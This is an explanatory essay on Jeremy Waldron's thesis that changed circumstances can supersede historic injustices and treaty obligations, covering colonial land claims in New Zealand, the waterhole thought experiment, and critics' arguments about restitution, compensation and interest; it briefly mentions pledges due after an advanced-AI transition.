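# When changed circumstances end old obligations: broken treaties, redress, and pledges made before advanced AI

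## What does it mean for an old obligation to be superseded?

An obligation is something one party owes another, such as a debt, a promised service or the return of stolen property. Most obligations end because someone acts on them, as when a debtor pays or a creditor forgives the debt. An obligation is superseded when it lapses because circumstances have changed, even though nobody fulfilled, forgave or repealed it. Philosophers also say that injustices can be superseded. For example, settlers may clearly do wrong when they seize a valley, but after enough has changed, the resulting division of land may no longer be unjust.

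In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, the New Zealand legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004) uses the name "supersession thesis" for the claim that changed circumstances can end an injustice. He had been developing it since 1992, chiefly with the land that Europeans took from indigenous peoples in New Zealand, Australia and North America in mind. The thesis requires a change that a theory of justice treats as relevant, such as a change in how many people depend on the land. A century without such a change would leave the injustice in place, whereas a statute that bars lawsuits after twenty years ends claims simply because time has passed. Waldron argues that after a relevant change, holding the land stops being unjust, so the holding itself no longer calls for a remedy. He treats whether the first owners deserve compensation for the original taking as a separate question.

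Treaties between colonial states and indigenous nations supply much of the historical evidence on how such obligations fare. Artificial intelligence is a newer reason to study the question, because some pledges made now will fall due only after a transition to advanced AI, the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed humans in most work and decisions. Someone may promise the public a share of wealth that AI has yet to create, or promise that a later civilisation will reward AI systems for having spared humanity. The civilisation that has to keep the pledge may have different members, different institutions and far more power than the people who made it. Its members could say, perhaps sincerely, that the promise no longer makes sense because the world has changed.

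### The ways an obligation can end

Suppose a fishing village on an island gives its harbour to the government, and the government promises in return to run a free ferry to the mainland.

If the government had promised a new pier instead of a ferry service, it could fulfill the obligation by building the pier and would then owe nothing more. A promise to run a ferry with no closing date can't be completed in that way, and many treaty promises to indigenous nations were similarly open-ended.

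The villagers can also release the government from its promise. They have this power because a promise creates a duty to the people who received it, not to the world at large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account, in which the person who receives a promise gains temporary authority over what the other party does in that one matter. Whoever has that authority can give it up. The government doesn't have it, so it cannot release itself from its own promise.

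If the two sides had agreed on fifty years, the duty would expire on a date they both chose. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the main code for treaties between states, adopted in 1969, a treaty ends as its own terms provide or whenever all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, a party generally cannot withdraw unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, so a treaty that sets no end date tends to remain in force.

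Suppose instead that parliament passes an act cancelling the ferry. This is a repeal. Lawyers call it abrogation when a state uses its own later law to end a treaty duty. The repeal may well stop the villagers from winning in the country's own courts, but it is more doubtful that it ends the obligation, since only one side took part. Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* bars a state from using its own law as an excuse for not performing a treaty.

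A government may also simply stop keeping its promise, but a breach does not in itself end the obligation. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles from the United Nations body that drafts codes of international law, requires a state that breaks an obligation to keep performing it and to make full reparation for the injury. Interest may be added to any money due. A serious breach allows the wronged party, but not the party at fault, to terminate the treaty. Under the articles, the wronged party can also lose its claim by validly waiving it or by conduct that amounts to valid acceptance of the loss, though silence is poor evidence of acceptance when people had no court to go to.

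Both texts concern dealings between states, and the convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force in 1980. Neither applies directly to a dispute over a nineteenth-century treaty with an indigenous nation. They are useful here because they carefully distinguish breaking an obligation from ending it.

Suppose the government keeps its word for sixty years, until a toll-free bridge opens and the ferry starts crossing empty. The villagers have not released the government from its promise, no term has run out, and parliament has not voted to end the service. If the duty to run the ferry has ended, the bridge ended it, and that would be supersession. By contrast, a storm that keeps the boat in port for a week excuses the government only while it lasts. The International Law Commission likewise says that when an emergency excuses a state from performing, the duty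 returns as the emergency passes, and the question of compensation for any loss stays open. Changed circumstances can also end a treaty obligation permanently under international law, either because an object the treaty cannot do without has been permanently destroyed or under the doctrine of fundamental change, which lawyers call *rebus sic stantibus*.

Most ways of ending an obligation leave evidence that an outsider can check, such as a receipt, a signed waiver, an expiry date or a statute. A claim that changed circumstances have superseded an obligation rests only on argument, and the party making it is usually the one that wants to be released.

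### Entitlements and promises

The villagers' claim to the harbour is an entitlement, which is a right to land or resources. They held the harbour before any government arrived and could keep everyone off it, whether or not the people they excluded had ever agreed to anything. The claim to the ferry rests on a promise, which is a duty that someone chooses to take on and is owed only to the people it was made to.

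Waldron's thesis was originally about entitlements. His main illustration concerns groups on a plain who must share a waterhole when the others dry up, though none of them has promised anything to anyone. The argument rests on need, since a right to exclude others that was reasonable in times of plenty may be indefensible in a drought. The same reasoning does not obviously apply to promises. Promises are useful partly because they hold when circumstances turn against them, and a ferry that the government would run only for as long as it suited the government is not worth a harbour. But people also make promises against background conditions they take for granted, and sometimes those conditions disappear. *The Half-Life of Treaties*, a lecture Waldron gave in 2005, is about how long a treaty lasts and how much change it can withstand.

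Treaties are hard cases because they often combine an entitlement with a promise. Under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, as Waldron describes it, Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty to the British Crown, along with a right of preemption, which is a prior right to buy their land. In return, the Crown promised to protect their property, their chiefly authority and their way of life. Māori already held title to their land, and the treaty added a promise to respect it. The Crown later acquired most of the South Island, some 34 million acres, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for a little over £14,750, leaving the tribe 35,000 acres. One complaint is that Ngāi Tahu lost land that was rightfully theirs, and another is that the Crown broke its word. The Waitangi Tribunal, which New Zealand set up in 1975 to hear such grievances, found repeated breaches of the treaty.

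An argument that answers one complaint may not answer the other. Someone who showed that the Crown's promises had lapsed would still have to explain what happened to the older title. Similarly, under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, ending a treaty does not relieve a state of duties it would have under international law anyway.

Timing also tends to favour the party that received the land. A nation that cedes territory performs its side more or less at once, while the state that gives assurances has to keep performing for as long as the treaty lasts. Under the convention, unless the parties agree otherwise, ending a treaty frees them from further performance but preserves the rights they have already acquired through it. On the island, that rule would let the government keep the harbour while the villagers lost the boat.

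### Restitution, compensation and the dead

Restitution means giving back the thing that was taken. Compensation means payment for a wrong or a loss, whether or not the thing comes back. The philosopher Caleb Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, uses cases to distinguish them. A thief can return land, but not oil that he has burned. A museum that sends a looted artefact home makes restitution, even if it pays nothing for the years of absence. An insurer that pays a household after a flood compensates the family without having wronged it. Whoever now holds a stolen thing can make restitution, so it can still be made long after the thief has died.

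Under the International Law Commission's scheme, a state must first make restitution by restoring the earlier situation, unless that is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Compensation covers any damage that restitution does not repair, including provable lost profits. If neither is enough, the state owes an acknowledgement or an apology.

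Changed circumstances bear most directly on restitution. Returning a valley a year after its seizure may inconvenience a few families, but returning it once a city stands there would be far more disruptive. The commission's articles also distinguish a wrong that is complete at one moment, even if its effects go on, from a wrong that continues for as long as the conduct does. If the government had seized the harbour by force, the seizure would have been over in a day, but keeping the villagers out would have continued every day after. Waldron's thesis applies to the keeping out. It gives a reason why that might at some point stop being wrong, but the original seizure would still have been a wrong. How much redress is still owed if the thesis is right remains disputed, and *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) defends the view that some is.

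Old claims can outlast everyone originally involved because a state or nation counts as the same party even as its members change. For the same reason, a government still owes money on bonds its predecessors sold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists other grounds for such claims: descendants may inherit a claim as they would inherit property, each failure to repair an old wrong may be a new wrong against people now living, and a community that spans generations may pass the harm on to its later members.

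### Predicting a breach and judging that a duty has ended

Whether a government will keep a promise is a separate question from whether the promise still binds it. In the ferry example, if there were no bridge but a new minister disliked the villagers and next year's budget had no money for the boat, the government would probably break its promise. The promise would still bind it, and the villagers would have a fair complaint when the service stopped. If there were a bridge and the minister was fond of the ferry, the boat would probably keep running, even though the government might no longer owe anyone a crossing.

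Some theories of promising make the two questions harder to separate. On expectation theories, breaking a promise is wrong because it betrays expectations the promise created, which suggests that a promise nobody believes creates no duty. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds such a theory, discussed the awkward case of the Profligate Pal, a friend who has broken so many promises that his latest one raises no expectations. Most people think the friend still has to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a problem for expectation theories, whose defenders must either deny the duty or find another source for it. David Owens's rival theory handles the case more easily. Owens holds that people who accept promises often want the authority to decide what the other person does, as well as to know what that person will do. A bad record makes a promise a less reliable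 guide to what someone will do, but it doesn't reduce that authority. If Owens is right, a state's long history of broken treaties gives everyone reason to distrust its next treaty, but no reason to think that treaty will bind it any less.

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, let a prediction cancel a duty in one situation. When no common power exists to enforce agreements and each side is trusting the other to perform later, a reasonable suspicion that the other side will default makes the covenant void. Hobbes added that the suspicion must rest on something new, because a person who promised despite a fear should not then use that fear as a reason not to perform. The exception protects whoever would have to perform first, but not a party that foresees its own default. By Hobbes's reasoning, a nation that saw fresh signs that the settlers would break a treaty could have refused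 to hand over its land, but after handing it over, the nation had nothing left to withhold.

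## How can a change of circumstances end an entitlement?

An entitlement to land does not rest on a promise, so something other than a lapsed promise must end it. Waldron argues that people have reasons for recognising one group's exclusive right to a place, and that those reasons can stop applying when the surrounding circumstances change.

He published the argument in 1992, both in *Historic Injustice*, a chapter in a book on justice and ethics in New Zealand, and in *Superseding Historic Injustice*, an article in the journal *Ethics*. The 2004 paper restates it and applies it to Israel and the Palestinians. Douglas Sanderson, a legal scholar who rejects the argument, complains that it has become something like conventional wisdom in an abstract posted on the law blog Turtle Talk, *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011).

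### The waterholes

Several groups live on a large plain, and each has taken possession of a waterhole. Everyone knows there are enough waterholes for all of them. Waldron thinks that in these conditions a group can reasonably use its waterhole without asking permission and turn outsiders away, since the outsiders have waterholes of their own.

Waldron gives no quantities, so the ones here are made up. Suppose one group, the Gs, owns a waterhole that yields 2,400 litres a day. There are 100 Gs and 100 Fs, their neighbours, and each person needs 10 litres a day. As long as the Fs have a working waterhole, the Gs may keep all 2,400 litres, including the 1,400 they don't need.

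Then every waterhole in the east of the plain dries up except the one the Gs hold, so the Fs now need 1,000 litres a day from it. The Gs acquired their waterhole fairly and have done nothing wrong since, but Waldron thinks they may no longer shut the Fs out. Their exclusive claim has fallen from 2,400 litres to at most 1,400. It may be lower still, because the Gs need only 1,000 litres themselves and might have to share the remaining 400. If a third group of 100 people had also lost its water, the three groups would need 3,000 litres, and an equal ration would be 8 litres per person. The Gs would then have no exclusive claim beyond their ration.

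In another version of the story, water is plentiful and the Fs' own waterhole is full, but out of greed they use violence to take 1,000 litres a day from the Gs' waterhole. They also refuse to let the Gs draw any water from theirs. This is plainly unjust. A drought then leaves only the Gs' waterhole working. The Fs go on drawing 1,000 litres a day, which is now the amount they could have demanded if they had arrived that morning as refugees. Waldron concludes that their use of the water is no longer an injustice and has become part of what justice requires.

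Waldron distinguishes this from the weaker claim that the Fs are still wronging the Gs but expelling them would be too harsh a remedy. Harrison summarizes him as holding that present demands of justice "in some sense override" those arising from past injustice, which could be read as the weaker claim. But on Waldron's view, the Gs no longer have a right to expel the Fs, so there is no such right to override. Compensation is a separate question and concerns only the water the Fs took before the drought, which comes to 300,000 litres if they had been at the waterhole for 300 days by then.

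In Waldron's last version, the Fs depend on the Gs' water because they invaded. Had they stayed at home, they could have walked from their dry waterhole to another one further west. But they have settled beside the Gs, and the walk from there is too long to survive. Waldron still thinks the Gs must share, at least until the Fs can practicably move elsewhere.

He expects the objection that aggressors deserve less than other thirsty people, and he is willing to grant it. But the Fs have small children who took no part in the raid and would die on the trek. Suppose 40 of the 100 Fs are children and the adults have forfeited any claim. The children still need 400 litres a day, so the Gs' exclusive claim still falls to at most 2,000 litres. Two generations later, every living F is in the same position as those children, having taken no part in the raid.

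This version resembles colonial history. Millions of people came to depend on land in New Zealand because of settlement, much of it unjust, rather than a natural disaster. Waldron accepts the implication that even when an army has forcibly expelled a population, justice has to respond to the people who are actually there if those expelled have no real prospect of returning. He also says that governments should block such expulsions and punish whoever carries them out. Critics object that his view rewards any wrongdoer who can hold on for long enough.

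### The argument in steps

Without the story, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Whether a group may justly take a resource and keep others away from it depends partly on circumstances, such as how scarce the resource is and who else needs it.
2. If circumstances affect what counts as a just acquisition, they also affect what counts as an unjust intrusion on it.
3. If they affect what counts as an unjust intrusion, they also affect whether continuing an intrusion is unjust.
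4. Circumstances of the relevant kind can change after an unjust intrusion has begun.
5. So a holding that began unjustly may, at some later time, no longer be unjust.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. To reject it, someone would have to hold that fair acquisition gives an owner the same rights however desperate other people become. Few philosophers go that far. Even Robert Nozick, the American libertarian whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is probably the best-known modern defence of historical property rights, held that someone who owns a waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes once all the others have dried up.

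Waldron's argument establishes only that supersession can happen, and he says that his thesis goes no further. How often it happens depends on the theory of justice used in the first premise. Someone who thinks that need limits property only when lives are at stake will find few cases outside deserts, while someone who thinks resources should go roughly where people need them will find a great many. The argument is compatible with both views, and much of the apparent disagreement about supersession is disagreement about how strong property rights were in the first place.

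Waldron intends the principles to stay the same as circumstances change. Under the same principle about water and thirst, the Fs are in the wrong before the drought and have protection after it. He isn't suggesting that people in 1860 had a different morality from ours, or that we should judge old seizures leniently because standards were lower.

### What would have happened otherwise

Nozick approached old wrongs differently. In his theory, a holding is just if people acquired it justly from nature or received it through just transfers, such as gifts and sales. When theft or fraud has broken this chain, a principle of rectification calls for making the best available estimate of what would have happened without the injustice (a counterfactual) and bringing holdings into line with it. *Is Global Rectificatory Justice Feasible?* points out that Nozick's theory, though designed to protect private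 property, could support a worldwide rectification of holdings if the wealth of rich countries came partly from plunder, theft and war.

Waldron doubted in 1992 that anyone could make the estimate. Suppose that in 1900 the government had simply seized the fishing village's harbour. To put the villagers' descendants in the position they would otherwise be in, we'd need to know what the villagers would have done with the harbour. They might have sold it cheaply during a slump, leaving their descendants with little from it today, or kept it until cruise ships came and made them all rich. Better archives wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on free choices that nobody ever made.

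A choice someone would have been sensible to make doesn't have the authority of one she actually made. You don't own my house just because it would have been rational for me to sell it to you last year. So assuming that the villagers would have chosen sensibly, and working out what that would have led to, doesn't settle who is entitled to what.

Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Nozick's test and the 1992 article, raises further difficulties. Without slavery, for example, different people would be alive now, so it is hard to say how much better off any living person would have been. It is also unclear why we should imagine away only one injustice when history contains so many. If we imagine away all of them, the resulting world is so unlike ours that it gives little guidance about who should hold what.

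The effects of a wrong also spread beyond the wrongdoer. A person who was given a stolen bicycle and has to return it is no worse off than if the theft had never happened. But as Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2021* (2021), a later set of notes for the same course, observes, the wages that slaveholders stole entered the wider economy, where innocent people gave things in exchange for them. Making someone repay those wages now would impose a loss on a person who did nothing wrong.

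The counterfactual argument is aimed at claims for a sum or a position calculated from an imaginary past. It doesn't answer the simpler claim that a particular valley belonged to a people, still does, and should be returned. Waldron distinguishes the two. Nozick's rectification repairs a wrong that may have ended long ago, while the supersession thesis is a separate argument, addressed to people who say the wrong continues because someone else still has their land.

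### When the land is no longer part of people's lives

Waldron's other 1992 argument starts from why people have property rights. On the account he found most plausible, they have them because they build plans around the things they control. A family that farms a field decides what to plant, where to live and what to teach its children partly because it expects to have the field next year. The legal scholar Gordon Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes the 1992 article's description of land as becoming "in effect a part of" the owner's life. On this account, taking the field is wrong because it wrecks the family's plans.

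But suppose the family never gets the field back. The parents find work in a town and the children grow up there. After sixty years the grandchildren have plans that don't involve the field. Waldron claims that the original reason for saying the field must be theirs has weakened, because losing it no longer disrupts anyone's life as it did at first. He wrote in 2004 that someone who lost a resource decades ago must have found another way to live since then, and will have put their efforts and feelings into that.

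Meanwhile, the people who hold the field have been growing attached to it. Waldron cites the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's observation that we are most unwilling to part with what we have long used and can easily live without things we never had. Waldron thinks a possessor's attachment must come to have some moral weight, even if the possessor originally drove someone else out. Otherwise, he argues, attachment couldn't strengthen a first occupier's claim either.

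Law can speed this up. People base their expectations about property largely on what the law will protect, so a government that backs an unjust possession helps create the expectations that may later justify leaving it in place. Waldron takes this as a reason for governments to decide such matters correctly from the start.

People may yearn for a lost place and organise their lives around regaining it, and he grants that deliberate efforts to keep a sense of attachment alive don't make it any less real. But a campaign to recover the land is not quite the attachment he has in mind. He would ask whether the place has a role in how they live now, apart from their demand for it. The answer will depend on the facts of each case. If the villagers were moved to a city on the mainland, their descendants may have very little to do with the harbour. If they were pushed half a mile along the shore and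 have fished there ever since, in sight of the harbour, the argument seems to me much weaker.

Fading attachment and scarcity can each end an entitlement without the other. The Gs are as attached to their waterhole after the drought as before, but they still have to share it. The family in the town might lose its claim to the field even if land were plentiful.

Waldron also considers a change in the balance of force. Hume thought that property begins when people tire of fighting and agree to respect whatever each has managed to keep. On that view, intruders who hold land for long enough may influence the agreement that determines who owns it. Waldron notes that this falls slightly outside his thesis, because for Hume nothing counts as unjust until such an agreement exists. For the same reason, the intruders have no ground for complaint if the people they displaced fight back.

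### What Waldron does not claim

In Waldron's theory, time alone does not change entitlements, and in the waterhole story the decisive change takes a single season. Sanderson's abstract on Turtle Talk is easy to misread on this point because it summarises Waldron as holding that entitlements fade over time. Even adverse possession, the legal rule that lets a long-term occupier acquire title, usually rests on things that come with time, such as settled expectations and lost evidence.

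He also denies that supersession is inevitable. A change in circumstances may leave an injustice as it was, or make it worse. If the drought had struck the Gs' waterhole and spared the Fs' own, the Fs would have had even less excuse for keeping the Gs away from theirs.

The prospect of supersession doesn't excuse anyone in the meantime either. Waldron says people should not commit an injustice, others should stop it, and if it has already happened they should reverse it at once. He thinks indigenous peoples are right to demand apologies and acknowledgement for the original wrongs, and that their descendants may be due at least symbolic compensation. But he rejects reversion, the idea that land and authority should simply go back to the original holders, who would then set the terms on which everyone else could use the land.

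He regards the settlements that Israelis have built in the occupied territories since 1967 as unjust. He allows that this injustice could one day be superseded, but he thinks the conditions for that are missing. The settlers aren't stranded, since every settlement is within a day's walk of a state that would take them back, and many settlers hope to enlarge that state rather than share the land with the people already there. He leaves undecided whether the Palestinian refugees' right to return has been superseded.

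### What changed in New Zealand

New Zealand's population is about twenty times what it was in 1840, and many people have both Māori and European ancestors. The millions of non-Māori have no other country to go to. Britain would not admit them, except for those with a limited right through a grandparent born there.

The land has changed as well. European methods of farming, mining and fishing greatly increased how much people could get from it, and farmers now use hill country that nobody could farm before. Settlers also brought in new species, built roads and railways, and founded the cities where most New Zealanders, Māori included, now live. Waldron says it "boggles belief" that justice could require much the same arrangement now as it did at first contact.

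That is hard to dispute, but the list is good evidence only that handing everything back as it stood in 1840 would be wrong, not that the present distribution is fair. In the waterhole case, we can work out from the drought how much each group needs, but we can't work out from a twentyfold rise in population how much of the South Island Ngāi Tahu should have. Some of the changes even weaken the case for the present distribution, since more productive land can support the newcomers on fewer acres. Waldron partly allows for this, accepting that Māori may well be getting less than their due, but he thinks one could show that from their situation today, without going back to the original taking.

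His ancestors came from England and Ireland four generations ago and worked on the South Island, and he says he is sure this affects his views. He also says he is "far from adamant" that the analysis behind the thesis is correct.

### Five forms of supersession

Waldron has described five ways an entitlement can be superseded. It can shrink because other people now need the resource, as at the waterhole. It can weaken because the people who lost a thing have built their lives without it, while others have built theirs around it. In his 2005 lecture, he adds that a group can keep its name but lose the functions that gave it the right, as he thinks happened when many Māori moved to cities and stopped relying on their tribes for welfare and protection. A claim to govern can lapse because people now expect a state to take responsibility for the economy, welfare and the environment across a whole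 country, which earlier authorities did not do. A treaty can go out of date when the conditions it was made for disappear.

The first two claims need only a change in the facts, not in the standards of justice. The claims about government and treaties also depend on changing ideas of what a state is for, so someone who accepts the waterhole argument can consistently reject them. Waldron says in the lecture that he had always left open before then whether writing an indigenous people's rights into a treaty would protect them from supersession.

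## What do critics say survives the change?

Several of Waldron's critics accept that changed circumstances can affect who may justly hold a piece of land, but they dispute how much else changes as a result. A government that no longer has to return a seized harbour might still owe rent, an apology or a share in running it. Other critics doubt that the relevant change has happened, or that the people who announce it are entitled to judge whether it has.

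### The reward for holding on

The most common objection is moral hazard, the economist's term for encouraging bad conduct by sparing people its consequences. If a seizure can stop being unjust once enough has changed, anyone who has seized land has a reason to keep it until then. Waldron grants that the worry can look remote when the seizure happened 150 years ago. It is more pressing for the Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which people were still building when he wrote. Many settlers expected the settlements to become more legitimate as they aged, and many opponents wanted to stop them quickly for the same reason.

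His first answer is that people must still stop or reverse an injustice at once. The prospect of supersession may even make this more urgent, because victims who foresee it suffer added despair in the meantime. Settlers who believe they are in the right have no reason to appeal to the thesis, because they see no injustice to supersede.

All this concerns what people ought to do, but moral hazard is about what they will do. A settler who expects his grandchildren to be allowed to stay has an incentive to build, whatever the thesis implies he ought to do. Waldron therefore considers a tougher proposal, to keep treating old seizures as unjust even after supersession so that future raiders expect no reward. He compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes, because the occupiers' descendants by then have a just claim to stay, and overriding it to deter others would be a new injustice.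 He concludes that if the thesis creates a moral hazard, justice requires us to accept it.

The philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore think this is too hasty, because principles of justice can also serve as public rules that people know about and plan around. Any workable set of rules will create some bad incentives, but they consider it fair to favor sets that create fewer. A research project at the University of Graz, where Waligore worked on the thesis, started from the hypothesis that the best version of the thesis depends partly on how strong an incentive it gives people to change circumstances unjustly.

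Waldron says in a footnote that his argument assumes we may not adjust the demands of justice to get a better system overall. Someone who shares that assumption should find the hanged man a fair comparison, but someone who thinks of principles as rules a society adopts will naturally ask what the rules encourage. Even on that view, the innocent grandchildren matter, and a rule that drove them out to die would be hard to defend. But a rule could let them stay and still discourage raids like the original one, for instance by charging them for what they use or requiring them to leave once they safely can.

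### Partial and dormant supersession

Meyer and Waligore have worked out what such rules might look like. In partial supersession, the old right loses some of its force but still affects the terms on which people share. In dormant supersession, the right is suspended only while the circumstances last. Suppose the raiders in Waldron's waterhole story are sharing their victims' water because a drought dried up their own. If a new waterhole appeared within reach, they would have to leave. Supersession would become final only if, for example, everyone had grown attached to the place over generations and expelling anyone would be wrong.

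Partial supersession is easiest to see when there is a surplus. The raiders may drink from the waterhole because they need the water, but that doesn't settle who gets the 400 litres a day that neither group needs. The original owners might keep all of it, or the raiders' descendants might have to maintain the well in return for their share.

The political philosopher Julio Montero argues that need entitles the newcomers to use the water but does not make them its owners. They may owe compensation, and they may have to move if they can meet their needs elsewhere. He thinks Argentina should respect the rights that Indigenous peoples held before colonisation, provided everyone in the territory has a minimum of justice, which includes having their basic needs met. Truccone (2024) writes in *Legacies of Historical Injustice* that Argentina took about 50 million hectares in the "Conquest of the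 Desert", a series of military campaigns in the late nineteenth century, and forced survivors onto land considered too poor for farming or cattle. It seems unlikely that Argentina needs to keep all 50 million hectares to meet everyone's basic needs.

Harrison also cites the philosopher Cara Nine's distinction between owning land and having the authority to make and enforce its laws. Restoring a people's authority over a region need not evict anyone, so the residents' need for somewhere to live is a weaker objection to it than to returning ownership. Waldron has a separate objection, that a modern state has to do many things earlier authorities did not. Meyer and Waligore point out that Waldron denies this gap in functions would have justified colonial governments in taking power, so he needs to explain why a similar gap now counts against giving power back. He could say that people have since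 come to depend on public hospitals and pensions. That is a good reason to keep providing these services, but it doesn't settle who should run them.

In his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron agreed that supersession comes in degrees and that the waterholes example lies at one end of the range. He did not accept that the newcomers' rights must always be reduced, either because their forebears took the water wrongly or because the others had it first. He thinks supersession can sometimes be full, so that the two groups share as equals and history gives neither a stronger claim to the spare 400 litres.

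### Payment when the land stays where it is

Harrison objects that even full supersession would end only one kind of claim. He moves the waterhole story to a small planet, where three groups of stranded explorers each have a stock of resources. After a disaster destroys the raiders' own stock, their descendants cannot return what they hold without dying.

They can still do a lot for their neighbours, such as reserving government posts for them, paying into a fund or guaranteeing them access to supplies. If they have nothing to spare, they can apologise publicly and sincerely. For Māori land, Harrison suggests that the government could help tribes buy property within their original holdings whenever it comes up for sale, which would not force anyone out of their home. He also points out that redress can happen in stages. A state could apologise and reform its institutions now and transfer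 land later, and the first steps might make the transfer more likely.

Harrison objects that Waldron's 1992 article uses "reparation" both for the return of land and for every other kind of redress. The article is directed at "full and not merely symbolic reparation", and Harrison thinks that phrase lets critics dismiss any offer short of returning the land as a token, and answer any larger offer by saying that circumstances have changed. By 2004, Waldron said clearly that compensation for the original wrong is a separate matter, so the objection fits his earlier work better.

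Harrison also says that claims to reparation are robust when circumstances change, but in one of his own examples a change ends such a claim. He ties reparation to injury, meaning that someone must be worse off because of the wrong. Suppose all three stocks run down until every group on the planet is barely surviving. The victims' descendants would then be just as poor even if the raid had never happened. Harrison accepts that they would have no claim to reparation, though any original victims still alive would keep theirs.

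### Claims from injury and claims from having been wronged

In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, the philosopher Felix Lambrecht argues that the problem comes from basing the claim on injury. On an injury-based account, people have a claim to redress only if a wrong has left them worse off, while on a wrong-based account it is enough that the act wronged them. Philosophers illustrate the difference with a trespasser who sleeps in a stranger's bed while the owner is away and leaves no trace. He has wronged the owner without harming them.

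Injury-based claims face the nonidentity problem, which Derek Parfit developed. On the usual definition, an act injures people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. But the Atlantic slave trade was so large an injustice that without it, probably nobody now alive would have been born, and people who would not have existed could not have been better off. So no living person whose life is worth living counts as injured by the slave trade, and on this account none of them has a claim to redress for it.

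Lambrecht considers other definitions of injury and finds that they fail in different ways. Under one, an act injures people only if it leaves them below some threshold for a decent life. Comfortable North Americans whose Jewish ancestors fled pogroms would then have no claim, and neither would most people whose bicycles are stolen.

Cause is also hard to establish over such long periods. If slavery had not impoverished a Black family in the United States, segregation laws or racist lending policies might have done so. A looser test, which requires only that a wrong contributed to an injury, produces absurd debts. Under that test, a man who parks illegally across my driveway would owe me for my injuries if I had to take the bus to work and terrorists attacked it.

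Wrong-based claims avoid both problems because they don't compare the present with a world in which the wrong never happened. For the same reason, they are harder to supersede. Population growth can change how much land people need, and later events can change how poor the victims' descendants are, but neither can change whether a government wronged someone in 1860. The form of redress can still depend on circumstances, since on Lambrecht's account it should respond to whatever made the act wrong. Sanderson argues that colonial governments violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions. A state that cannot return the land may still be able to restore that right.

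This leaves the problem of showing that an act can wrong people who were not yet born. Lambrecht sketches two possible solutions without endorsing either. The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks slavery marked Black Americans as an inferior type of person, and so also wronged later members of that type. Sanderson argues that Canada subordinated Indigenous governments to its own and still does. Sanderson's argument is easier to accept, though mainly because the wrong it describes hasn't stopped.

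Some philosophers object that people who owe their existence to a wrong would surely have waived their right against it. Lambrecht replies that only the holder of a right can decide to waive it, so nobody else can assume that they would. He adds that descendants would have strong moral reasons not to waive the right, since the same acts wronged their ancestors.

He also defends only the possibility of some redress and leaves open how much, so an apology might sometimes be enough. He concentrates on individuals, but a tribe like Ngāi Tahu existed before the Crown bought its land, which suggests that the tribe itself can be worse off than it would otherwise have been. However, the philosopher David Heyd, whose paper Truccone summarises, argues that appealing to groups does not get around the nonidentity problem.

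### A debt with interest

In his 2022 reply Waldron accepted much of this. Supersession, he said, applies to claims for restitution and not to compensation for the wrong itself. He described three things a wrongdoer may have to pay for:

- the original act
- the failure to pay for that act on time, which works like interest on a debt
- each further repetition of the wrong, for as long as the unjust holding goes on

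When supersession occurs, the wrong is no longer being repeated, so no further debt accrues for repeating it. The wrongdoer still owes what had already accrued, and interest on that debt can keep growing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fishing village's government owes 100 for seizing the harbour by force and 5 for each year that it keeps the villagers out. If the duty to return the harbour lapses after a century, the government owes 600 before any interest, compared with 350 if the duty lapses after fifty years. On this view, the date of supersession matters a great deal, and it may be very hard to establish.

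The interest matters even more. Here is what a single debt of 100 comes to if nobody pays it for 150 years:

| Annual rate | Simple interest | Interest compounded yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 400 | about 1,950 |
| 5 per cent | 850 | about 150,800 |

With compounding, the higher rate makes the debt about 77 times larger. A dispute among historians over whether the original loss was 100 or 200 would change the total only by a factor of two. The legal rule on compounding also makes a large difference. According to *Compound Interest in International Disputes*, the traditional view is that tribunals may award only simple interest. In a dispute between an American contractor and the government of Iran, a federal court in Washington suggested that the ban on compound interest was part of customary international law. The appeals court called that a mistake but still declined to award compound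 interest. Even simple interest can make up most of an award, as it did in the one the Sioux won for the Black Hills.

Waldron's distinction does not settle which rate is right. At a high enough rate, a state could be excused from returning a valley and still owe more than the valley is worth. Meyer and Waligore argue that his account of compensation generates many more claims about the past than he realises, and that it fits poorly with his view that justice should look mainly to the present. Their criticism seems fair, because compensation has to come from people living now, usually taxpayers who did nothing wrong. If taxpayers' needs can defeat a claim to land, it is not obvious why they could not also defeat, or at least reduce, a claim for its value in money.

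### Whether the injustice is over

Sanderson thinks Waldron's main error is to treat the wrong as something that happened long ago. In his abstract on Turtle Talk, he agrees that circumstances have changed but says that governments are still wronging Indigenous people, and that putting this right will probably require sacrifice. Esme Murdock, a philosopher at San Diego State University, argues that settler colonialism is continuous, and that Waldron relies on European ideas of time that describe it badly. She thinks talk of superseded sovereignty puts Indigenous nations themselves, as well as the injustices against them, in a past that nobody can recover. She also doubts that modern institutions serve everyone they govern, and traces American policing to slave patrols.

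Calling an injustice "ongoing" can mean that the original owners still don't have their land. Waldron agrees that they don't, but his thesis is about whether their exclusion is still unjust, so pointing out that it continues does not answer him. "Ongoing" can also mean that a state is committing new wrongs, by ignoring Indigenous governments or neglecting the people it claims to serve. Population growth since 1840 does not excuse those wrongs.

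The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev prefers to speak of "enduring injustice", which has roots in the past but matters because it persists. Indigenous peoples, he says, may see today's state as the same one that broke its treaties with their ancestors, and its record since then may have given them little reason to trust it. He also prefers the term because citizens tend to care less about past wrongs than present ones, and he hopes that showing them how an injustice has endured will help them care more about it.

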